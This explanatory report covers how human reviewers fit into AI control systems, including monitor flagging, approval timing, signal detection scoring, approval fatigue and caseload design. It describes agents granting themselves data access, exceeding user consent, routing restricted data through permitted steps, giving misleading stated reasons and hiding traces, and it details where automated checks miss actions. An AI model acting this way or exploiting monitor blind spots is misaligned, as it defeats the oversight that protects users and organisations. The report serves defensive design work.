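# Designing the human reviewer roles in AI control

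## What human reviewers do in an AI control system

AI control is the part of AI safety research that looks for safeguards that would hold even if an AI system were working against the people who run it. Most alignment research aims to give the system good goals, and control researchers assume that this may have failed. *LLM Wardens* (2026), a paper on protecting chatbot users from persuasion, describes two broad approaches: detecting and preventing unsafe actions, and limiting what the model can access. Greenblatt and colleagues proposed protocols of this kind for language models in 2023. Researchers have since applied control techniques to AI agents as they run, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), but nobody has yet demonstrated a full safety case, meaning a structured argument that control techniques are enough to make a powerful and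 possibly misaligned system acceptable to deploy.

In this setting, an agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as running commands or sending messages. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) compares a possibly misaligned model to an untrusted insider at a company, which restricts the insider's access and logs and audits their activity. An automated check that uses few resources screens all the model's output, and the most suspicious or unclear cases go on to more capable checks that use more resources. The last check is often a person.

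### One case, from agent to approver

Suppose a fictional software company has AI agents that take 200,000 actions on an ordinary day. An automated monitor, usually a second AI model, scores each action for signs of harm and flags 600 of them for people to read. Three of the 600 are harmful. Reading a flagged action properly takes about six minutes. These invented numbers make it easier to work out how much reviewer time a given design would take and how many harmful actions it would catch.

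One of the agents is speeding up a slow sales report. About forty steps in, it issues a command that would give its own account permission to read the table of customer payments. The monitor gives the command a high score and puts it in the review queue, which makes it a flagged case.

A reviewer sees the original request, the steps that led up to the command, the command itself and a note in which the agent explains that the report combines sales with payments. She looks at the report's code and finds that it never uses payment data. She has to judge whether the action is harmful, but not whether the agent is scheming, confused or badly instructed, which she probably couldn't determine in six minutes. She marks the action harmful and escalates it to someone with more authority.

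That person is the approver, who decides what happens next. The approver can refuse the command and let the agent carry on, suspend the agent, withdraw its credentials, or have someone read the rest of the session. The approver can also let the command run after finding that the reviewer overlooked a legitimate reason for it.

OpenAI runs a system roughly like this on its own coding agents. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads each session's tool use and internal reasoning, then sends suspicious cases to people. The monitor looks for behaviour that seems to conflict with the user's intent or the company's security and compliance rules.

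### Approval before the action, review after it

The reviewer in the payments case has a different job depending on whether she is reading a command that is waiting for her verdict or one that ran last night.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, favours review before an output takes effect. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats oversight of a live system as the most consequential kind because a person can still step in at that point. If the approver refuses the payments command in advance, the agent never sees a payment record. If he reads about it the next morning, he can withdraw the permission, but someone then has to find out what the agent read in the meantime and where it put that data.

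Approval becomes impractical at high volume. At six minutes each, 200,000 actions a day would take 20,000 hours to review, or 2,500 people working eight hours without a break. The 600 flagged cases take 60 hours, which a modest team can manage, but each action held for approval still leaves an agent idle for at least six minutes, and longer when there is a queue. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the trade-off in the field's usual terms. A person "in the loop" approves each decision. This is the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping when volume is high. A person "on the loop" watches and intervenes in exceptions. A person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance, which scales well but detects individual harms late. The paper recommends layering the three according to the stakes.

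*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) says it is impossible for people to approve each action once agents carry out long, complex chains of actions. It recommends requiring approval at defined points, combined with monitoring, review in batches and help from other AI systems.

Besides speed, later review has the advantage that the reviewer can see what the agent did with the permission it gave itself. A reviewer who approves in advance has to predict this from an unfinished sequence. The choice of timing is therefore partly a trade-off between how much reviewers know and how much they can still do. OpenAI's monitor reads sessions after they end, so the people behind it know a good deal about each case but can only respond to what has already happened.

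### Where the reviewer sits, and what the role requires

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight in a way that fits AI control well. Oversight is a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular job to a tolerable level. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law give them reason to. Because oversight must be deliberate, an organisation has to assign people to the role and train them, and a colleague who happens to notice something odd doesn't count. Oversight is effective under this definition if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so the number of cases a team has read is no evidence that its oversight works.

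Gaube and colleagues divide the work of human reviewers into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, people watch single outputs and stop, change or override them before harm occurs. In the systemic layer, people look for patterns across many tasks, then retrain or redesign the system or change how the organisation uses it. In the compliance layer, people enforce regulatory and contractual duties. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might order a model to be retrained because of patient reports. One person can hold roles in several layers.

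At the software company, the reviewer and the approver work in the real-time layer when they decide on a command that is still waiting for approval. Refusing it stops that one command, but agents can still grant themselves permissions. To change that, the reviewer and the approver have to pass the case to the engineers in the systemic layer. Gaube and colleagues include this handover in their process for risks that frontline staff cannot deal with themselves. Reading a single session after it has ended does not fit neatly into either layer. It comes too late to count as real-time oversight under Gaube and colleagues' definition, yet it concerns one case rather than a pattern. An organisation that relies on such reviews would benefit from writing down what its reviewers can still change at that point.

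An organisation can fill all these roles and still have nobody able to prevent anything. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the purpose of oversight. They identify four conditions for achieving this and argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if all four hold.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the person's decisions by default. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, the British exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. For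 agents, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists the powers that reviewers need, including stopping an agent, pausing a workflow, revoking access to tools and rolling back staged actions. If an organisation gives those powers only to approvers, a reviewer can make a difference only by escalating, which is a pseudo-option if nobody reads the escalations.

The second condition, epistemic access, means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what they would lead to. This knowledge need not be perfect, but a reviewer who could not open the sales report's code would have had only the agent's note to rely on.

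Self-control means that the person can choose any available course of action and follow it through, which includes being able to pay attention. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander. They count this oversight as ineffective, and the problem is the job itself. Lack of sleep can also make oversight ineffective.

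The last condition is fitting intentions, meaning that the person has to want to reduce the risk. Role conflicts commonly undermine this. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must also check an AI system's shortlist for fairness, and whose only remedy for unfairness is to invite candidates who look weaker on paper. For the same reason, an engineer whose release date depends on an agent's work is a poor choice to review that agent.

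Some features of a job affect several conditions at once. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to contrary evidence, reduces what a reviewer knows, and Sterz and colleagues think it can also erode self-control and intentions. Accountability may lead people to take more care over decisions they must justify, or to stop overriding the system because each override means a report to file. *Don't blame me* (2026) adds some experimental evidence that power and knowledge are connected. Participants oversaw a drone that crashed, and those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally linked to the crash, than those who had one. This suggests that taking decisions away from reviewers could also weaken their sense of understanding the case, though what people feel they know may differ from what they do know.

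Designers of the role can give reviewers power, information and reasonable working conditions, but they have less control over reviewers' intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to the design of the overseer's job, suggests only that satisfying and motivating work makes good intentions more likely.

The four conditions can be criticised as vague because they don't specify how much power is "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues left this open on purpose, since a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different amounts. They also don't say how much effectiveness is enough in a given setting. An organisation can use the conditions to find out why a role cannot work, but not to measure how well its reviewers are doing.

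### How the job differs from quality checking

Reading flagged cases is a lot like inspecting a production line. A person examines each item and gives a verdict, and most items are fine. Production inspectors can learn a great deal from a random sample, but a random sample is close to useless in control because harmful actions are so rare. Suppose the three harmful actions are the only ones among the day's 200,000. An inspector who drew 600 actions at random each day would come across a harmful one about every 111 days. The monitor makes the work possible by raising the prevalence, the share of reviewed cases that are truly harmful, from 1 in 67,000 to 1 in 200. That is still very low. A reviewer who reads for six hours a day gets through 60 cases and sees a harmful one roughly every three days, without being told which one it is.

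The other difference from inspecting castings is that an agent can influence its reviewer. It writes much of what she reads, including code comments, summaries and its stated reasons, and it may try to persuade her. Even if it does not, its stated reasons may be wrong. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues point to experiments in which language models gave a logical argument for an answer they had taken from a hint they should not have used. They write that a model could fool its overseers by saying one thing and doing another. In the payments case, the reviewer could check the agent's note against the report's code.

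Much of the practical advice on overseeing agents does not address this difference. For example, the Singapore Consensus's companion report on managing the risks of agents covers agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, but expressly excludes agents that pursue misaligned goals while working as built. The difficulty of reviewing large volumes of AI output is also poorly studied. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to that volume.

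Designers therefore have to borrow from other fields. Gaube and colleagues point to decades of research on people who supervise automation in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. Findings about the supervisors themselves, such as how long they can concentrate and what tires them, should carry over fairly well. Findings about which errors they notice are a weaker guide, because an AI model might deliberately hide its failures, which an autopilot does not do.

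### Measuring a reviewer's judgement

Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task. Psychologists use signal detection theory to score people who must say whether a faint signal is present. The theory starts with two rates. The catch rate is the share of harmful cases that a reviewer marks as harmful, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the reviewer marks as harmful.

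Judging a reviewer requires both the catch rate and the false alarm rate, because a reviewer who marks everything as harmful has a catch rate of 100%. Overall accuracy can't replace them. If 3 of 600 cases are harmful, a reviewer who approves all 600 is 99.5% accurate but useless, because they catch none of the harmful ones. A reviewer who catches 70% of the harmful cases and raises false alarms on 5% of the harmless ones is useful, but only about 95% accurate.

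The theory assumes that each case leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion, which varies around a low average for harmless cases and a higher one for harmful cases. In the simplest version, both distributions are bell curves of the same width. The reviewer marks a case as harmful whenever suspicion passes a personal cut-off. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well the reviewer can tell harmful cases from harmless ones. The criterion, c, is the cut-off's position relative to the midpoint between the averages, and measures how much suspicion the reviewer needs before marking a case as harmful.

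Both follow from the two rates:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is 0.524 and z(5%) is −1.645. For the reviewer with a 70% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate, d′ = 0.524 + 1.645 = 2.17 and c = −(0.524 − 1.645) / 2 = 0.56. These formulas can be checked by setting the average for harmless cases at zero. If 5% of harmless cases lie above the cut-off, the cut-off must be at 1.645. If 70% of harmful cases lie above it, their average must be 0.524 higher, at 2.17, so the distance between the two averages is d′. The midpoint between the averages is 1.085, and the cut-off lies 0.56 above that, which is c.

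At a criterion of zero, a reviewer misses harmful cases at the same rate as she raises false alarms on harmless ones. A positive criterion means reluctance to call a case harmful. The same reviewer, with the same d′ of 2.17, can produce very different days at the software company depending on where she puts her cut-off:

| Criterion c | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Harmful cases caught per day, of 3 | Harmless cases escalated per day, of 597 |
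|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24 | 44% | 1% | 1.3 | 6 |
| 0.56 | 70% | 5% | 2.1 | 30 |
| −0.20 | 90% | 19% | 2.7 | 112 |

The approver receives about 32 escalations a day in the middle row, of which two are real, and about 115 in the bottom row, of which fewer than three are real. Approvers spend most of their time on false alarms even when the reviewers are good.

The best row depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The cut-off that minimises the total loss from errors satisfies d′ × c = ln(N / R), where N is the number of harmless cases for each harmful one, here 199, and R is the loss from a miss divided by the loss from a false alarm. If the two errors are equally bad, c is 2.44 and the catch rate is about 9%, so a reviewer who tries to be right as often as possible would let through about nine harmful cases in ten. The middle row is best if a miss is about 59 times as bad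 as a false alarm, and the bottom row if it is about 300 times as bad. A false alarm takes some of the approver's time and delays one agent, and a leaked payments table could easily do more damage than 300 false alarms. Reviewers each have to guess this ratio if their organisation never discusses it.

Separating d′ and c also helps diagnose a falling catch rate, since a change in either can cause it. According to Gaube and colleagues, successful monitoring requires that the relevant information is available and that reviewers notice it and interpret it correctly. Better tools, more time and training affect these conditions and should raise d′. Instructions, the perceived consequences of a mistake and fear of escalating needlessly mostly change c. More training will therefore do little for a reviewer who already sees the problem but has learned that raising it isn't appreciated.

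The model's limits matter more here than in a perception laboratory. A single d′ averages over easy and hard cases, and an agent that hides its traces makes the most dangerous cases the hardest, so a score measured on poorly hidden examples will overstate how well the reviewer detects dangerous ones. The score also covers only the cases the monitor flags. If the monitor flags 80% of all harmful actions and reviewers catch 70% of those, together they catch 56%, and even a perfect reviewer could not raise that above 80%.

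## Deciding which actions a person should review

Holding every suspicious action for a person to review works only if the person reads the two-hundredth request as closely as the first. Programmers have tried this on a large scale with AI coding agents, which ask for permission before running a command or changing a file, sometimes hundreds of times a day. Many of these programmers no longer read the requests closely.

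### How harmless requests teach people to approve

Nearly all permission requests are harmless, so a programmer who spends half a minute reading one usually makes the same decision as if they had clicked "approve" straight away. After a few hundred requests, reading starts to feel like a waste of time, and programmers begin to approve requests without reading them. This is called approval fatigue. People rarely notice it in themselves, because almost every careless approval turns out to have been correct.

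Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey. Of the 107 respondents who answered its questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the second figure is probably too low because it is self-reported. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent.

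Knowing about the risks of agents doesn't seem to make developers much more careful when they approve actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 70% among developers who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so heavier use doesn't seem to fully explain it.

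Records of actual behaviour show a similar drift over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenth. The same projects did not become more lenient towards code written by people, so either the agents' code or the reviewers' view of it had changed. Yu and colleagues lean towards habit, but they did not directly measure the code's quality, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. Separating habit from justified trust requires testing reviewers with requests that are known to be harmful.

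### The Claude Code trial

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of whether people approve dangerous commands when using Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text was different, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which an automated check allows or blocks each action without asking the user.

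The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers refused 6 that the check had allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
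| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a refusal or a block is enough to stop a command, the two together stop 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the automated check therefore raises the catch rate by only 0.6 percentage points and requires that person to answer every prompt in the session.

People might still be worth adding if they caught commands that the check missed, but the testers in this trial caught only 6 of the 116 that it let through. If their refusals had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 (13.6%). The commands that got past the check probably also looked the most ordinary to people.

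Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The check's catch rate stayed flat. Testers had also been working longer by the later prompts, so tiredness may explain part of the fall in their refusal rate.

The 13.6% figure is not a reliable forecast for reviewers in AI control. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had nothing of their own to lose. Someone protecting their own customer database would presumably check more carefully. Each prompt also interrupted the testers in the middle of another task, whereas a reviewer's job is to read. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

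Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, not the same people over time. Testers also had no chance to learn from a catch or a miss. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for them, so it is impossible to calculate d′. The low catch rate could mean that testers failed to recognise the danger, were reluctant to refuse, or didn't read the prompt. The last explanation seems the most likely, since the commands were clearly dangerous.

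Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, because it had built the check that did better and published the trial when announcing that auto mode would become the default for most subscribers. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post on the announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to approve every few steps does not produce safe behaviour. But he notes that the check still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. Auto mode is now the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

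Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in sessions from real work that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the trial, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different kinds of work.

The trial is still the best available measurement of how well people catch a harmful request in a long run of harmless ones. Even if dedicated reviewers did four times as well as the testers, they would catch 54% of harmful commands, well below the automated check's rate.

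### Why people reject plans more often than prompts

Claude Code can also present a plan for the user to approve before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of single permission prompts. These rates alone are not enough to conclude that people are good at reviewing plans and bad at reviewing actions, or that an organisation should have its reviewers approve plans.

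The gap does show that users are willing to refuse. The same population approves 97% of prompts but sends back two plans in five, so general indifference or a fear of saying no can't explain the high approval rate for prompts. But neither rate measures how often users catch harmful actions. If nearly all commands are safe, a perfectly attentive user would also approve nearly all of them. People can also reject a harmless plan because it is clumsy or because they have thought of something better. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. The Claude Code data doesn't include any test of whether users would notice a deliberately planted dangerous plan.

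Single prompts may be hard to judge partly because they leave out context. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions proposed by an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. With a conventional prompt that described only the next step, volunteers approved 55% of the harmful actions. When they could also see the original instructions and a history of the agent's earlier steps, they approved between 24% and 33%, depending on the layout. They also took about twice as long over each decision and turned down slightly more of the legitimate requests.

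Some of the harm in that experiment was not visible in the final step. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and only the file's history reveals the problem. A reviewer who sees one prompt at a time could read the final request in full and still approve it.

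Having a person approve the plan would not have caught the payments case at the software company, because the plan would have been to speed up a sales report and nobody would have had a reason to reject it. An approved plan is useful later, as a baseline that makes a request for payment data stand out. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey seem to want something like this. Among those who had intervened because an agent changed more than they asked, 59% wanted it to check in whenever it departed from the original plan, compared with 34% of the others.

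Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review. Code review can miss harmful actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

### Alert overload in medicine

Hospitals and clinics have dealt with a similar problem for longer. Software warns doctors about drug interactions or reminds them that a patient is due for a vaccine, and doctors dismiss most of these alerts. One common explanation is that people receive too many uninformative alerts at once to pick out the useful ones, which calls for fewer alerts. Another is that people grow numb to any alert they see for long enough, which calls for changing the alerts over time.

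*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue, too many alerts and too many repeats, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. At that rate, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders when there are three per visit would accept 14% at four and about 10% at five. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that the clinician had already received about the same patient that year.

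The total amount of work, measured in patients and visits, made no difference. Clinicians also did not become less responsive to newly introduced reminders over the months, although Ancker and colleagues could follow only six of these reminders. They cite an earlier study in which the response rate for one type of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so people may become less responsive to some alerts and not others.

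For AI control, this suggests that the content of the review queue matters at least as much as its length. If an agent runs the same harmless command forty times and the monitor flags it each time, a reviewer should see it once, with a note that it occurred forty times. The comparison has limits, because doctors are often right to dismiss an alert, and the study measured how often they accepted alerts, not how often they made mistakes. Removing irrelevant alerts may also help less than hoped. Ancker and colleagues describe a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before it retired the irrelevant ones and 86% afterward.

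People who receive too many alerts tend to turn them off or bypass them. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found that 30 of the 48 studies that looked at alerts reported mainly negative effects, and that nurses in some hospitals deliberately switched alarms off. Programmers do much the same with permission requests. Anthropic found that almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off altogether. Skipping approval has consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and in 80 of them the user had set the agent to run without approval.

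Security operations centres, where analysts review alerts from intrusion-detection software, resemble AI control more closely than clinics handling drug-interaction alerts do, because intruders try to go unnoticed. Lessons from medicine about repeated alerts and alert volume should still apply to both security operations and AI control.

### Sorting actions into four routes

It is better for an organisation to decide in advance which types of action need human review, because otherwise reviewers will make that choice themselves when they are tired. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and having people review actions that are high-impact, irreversible, unfamiliar, directed outside the organisation or hard for the system to classify.

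Three properties of an action are enough for a workable procedure: severity, reversibility and the need for human judgement. Severity is how bad the worst plausible outcome would be. Anthropic graded harm on a scale that would serve as a starting point, where overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Reversibility is whether someone could undo the action and would notice in time to do so. An action needs human judgement if the verdict depends on something that a person can find out and the automated check can't, such as what the employee who set the task meant.

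| Route | Which actions belong there | Example at the software company |
|---|---|---|
| Block by rule | Severe, and no ordinary task requires them | An agent changes its own permissions or turns off logging |
| Leave to the automated check | Minor, or trivial to undo | An agent edits a file in its own project folder |
| Batch for later reading | More serious, but someone can still undo them after reading | An agent changes who inside the company receives a report |
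| Hold for a person | Severe or impossible to undo, and legitimate in some circumstances | An agent sends customer figures to an outside auditor |

Under this procedure, the payments command should never have reached a reviewer for approval. No ordinary task requires an agent to give its own account new permissions, so a rule can refuse the command immediately. If the sales report does need payment data, an employee can grant access in the usual way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists more than twenty such rules, including one against agents modifying their own permission settings. The attempt should still go into the batch for later reading, because it is worth knowing that an agent tried this.

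A rule will sometimes block a harmless action, but this need not take much of anyone's time. In auto mode, the agent receives the refusal with an explanation and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it has to stop and ask a person. Cursor's *Auto review* reports that a similar check in the company's coding tool blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats.

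Access to confidential data belongs with the irreversible actions, even though it leaves the data intact, because once an agent has read the payments table, nobody can undo that. Such access is easy to put in the wrong row. Claude Code lets agents read files without consulting its automated check, on the grounds that reading changes nothing, and 98.1% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. The auditor example also shows that the sorting must depend on where a file came from as well as where it is going.

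Reviewers need to read each batch while the actions in it can still be undone. If the company keeps deleted files for 30 days, someone can review deletions once a week and restore any files that shouldn't have been deleted. If it keeps them for only a day, a weekly review comes too late to restore most of them. Engineers can often move an action out of the approval queue by making it easier to undo, for example by delaying outgoing emails for an hour or keeping a copy of every deleted table.

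Few actions should need approval in advance, so that a request for approval is unusual. These might include critical or security-sensitive changes and changes to live systems. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of the developers wanted an agent to check with them before changing live systems. Suppose the company sorts its 600 flagged cases a day so that a rule blocks 90, a slower, more thorough automated check settles 330, and people review 150 later and 30 in advance. At six minutes per case, human review would take 18 hours a day instead of the 60 needed to review all 600. Even if reviewers took 20 minutes on each of the 30 cases held for approval, the total would be only 25 hours.

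Existing products follow the same general idea. Bengio and colleagues describe how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that acts on websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires live supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Evidence that sorting improves decisions is more limited. Tiered alerts are a popular proposal in medicine, but the review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* found support for them only in single-site studies.

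Having a model sort out harmless actions frees up a reviewer's attention, but one experiment suggests that it does not guarantee better decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. People who decided on all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. When a model approved the harmless actions and left ten for the person, people blocked 53.9%. However, the session took only a couple of minutes, so fatigue had little time to build up, and some of the excessive actions were arguably welcome, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight.

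Yan's third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money or deleting things. They blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that came back to them. Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision to a moment when saying yes is easier, even though it feels prudent when writing the rule. An organisation should therefore be suspicious of a sorting scheme that puts most actions in the last row of the table.

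### When the automated check is wrong

One objection to this procedure is that it leaves most of the work to automated checks, which can miss some kinds of harmful action. If one of the company's three harmful actions is among the 330 cases that the second check settles, and the check passes it, no person will see it.

The objection is right about the blind spots. Anthropic reports that the check behind auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly counted the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic writes that auto mode is no substitute for careful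 human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

Other checks have similar weaknesses. Hossain and colleagues built one that traces where files came from, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. Yan tested a model that sorted software tools by their consequences, and found that a "never" rule based on its labels would have let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped. Sending the model's low-confidence labels to a person reduced this only to 11%, because the model was confident in most of its mistakes. This is a problem for the common advice, also given by Microsoft, to send people the actions that are high-impact or uncertain.

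In AI control, the check and the agent may also be built on similar models and make the same mistakes. An organisation that buys its agents may find this hard to investigate. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizeable gaps in transparency and user control.

Having a person approve every action as well would not fill these gaps. In the Claude Code trial, the person approving commands caught 6 of the 116 that the check had missed. People are more useful if the organisation gives them the kinds of decisions the check gets wrong. For example, the check has to infer from the conversation whether someone agreed to an action, while a reviewer can ring the employee who set the task and ask. Severe actions that depend on consent should therefore always go to a person, even if the check clears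 them with high confidence.

Reviewers could also replace the second stage of Anthropic's two-stage check for actions that are both severe and irreversible. The first stage, a fast filter, missed 6.6% of the 52 excessive actions but would have blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. The slower second stage re-examines whatever the filter stops, which reduces false blocks to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. Across the software company's 200,000 daily actions, the filter alone would produce about 17,000 false alarms, far too many for people to read. But if only 300 of those actions were both severe and irreversible, and the filter's error rate were the same for them, it would produce about 25 false alarms a day, which would take two and a half hours to read. To match the two-stage check's 17% miss rate, reviewers would need to catch about 89% of the excessive actions the filter sends them. That target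 is demanding, but an organisation can test whether its reviewers meet it.

Reviewers should also read a sample of the severe actions that the check has passed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also suggests reserving a share of decisions for people so that they stay in practice. When reviewers find an action that the check should have caught, the organisation can write a new rule or move that type of action to the approval queue. It can also remove the access that made the action possible, which is the approach Willison favours. For example, if an agent that works on sales reports can't access the payments table, nobody needs to watch for it misusing that table.

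## Setting caseloads, shifts and breaks

After sorting, the software company still has about 180 flagged cases a day for people to read. It has to decide how many cases each reviewer should take, how long they should read without a break, and how many reviewers to hire. The most useful evidence comes from people who watch screens for a living, especially airport staff who check baggage X-rays for weapons.

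### How attention declines during a long watch

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why radar operators on British aircraft were missing German submarines. He built a laboratory version of their job, in which observers watched a pointer move round a blank white background in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. In his results, published in 1948, accuracy dropped steeply during the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that later studies have mostly found the same early drop in group averages, although individuals often don't follow the curve.

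One explanation is that a demanding task uses up a limited supply of attention. Several studies support this, having found a steeper decline when the task was harder or when people had slept badly. A rival explanation is that the task is so monotonous that people get bored and their minds wander. This fits other experiments, in which people did better when the task was more varied or engaging. Reviewers need rest if their attention is depleted, but more interesting work if they are bored.

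Other psychologists think that people unconsciously weigh the task against whatever else they could be doing, and gradually put in less effort when the task offers little in return. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, conclude that no single theory explains the decline. They point to new experiments in which greater motivation and interest reduced both mind wandering and the fall in performance, which is hard to explain if people have run out of attention.

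Hemmerich and colleagues describe recent analyses in which people became more reluctant over time to report a signal and had more lapses, moments when they weren't really looking. Evidence that they became worse at telling signals from noise is less consistent. In signal detection theory, the criterion c rises while d′ may stay the same. A rise in c alone could lower a reviewer's catch rate from 70% to 44% over a shift. A break, or a reminder of how much harm a miss could do, therefore seems more likely to help than more training.

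Some critics think the decrement occurs largely because laboratory tasks are dull and have no consequences. Hemmerich and colleagues disagree, citing similar declines among drivers of automated cars and people doing surveillance work. But they also cite a study of people reading mammograms, a task with much higher stakes than watching a pointer, which found that the readers' ability to detect signs of cancer did not decline with time.

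### The 20-minute limit for baggage screeners

The European Commission (2013) required that people screening cabin baggage at airports normally review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a stretch, then do something else for at least 10. Its 2015 regulation sets the same limit and extends it to hold baggage and cargo. The limit applies only when the images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) amended other parts of the 2015 regulation but left the limit unchanged.

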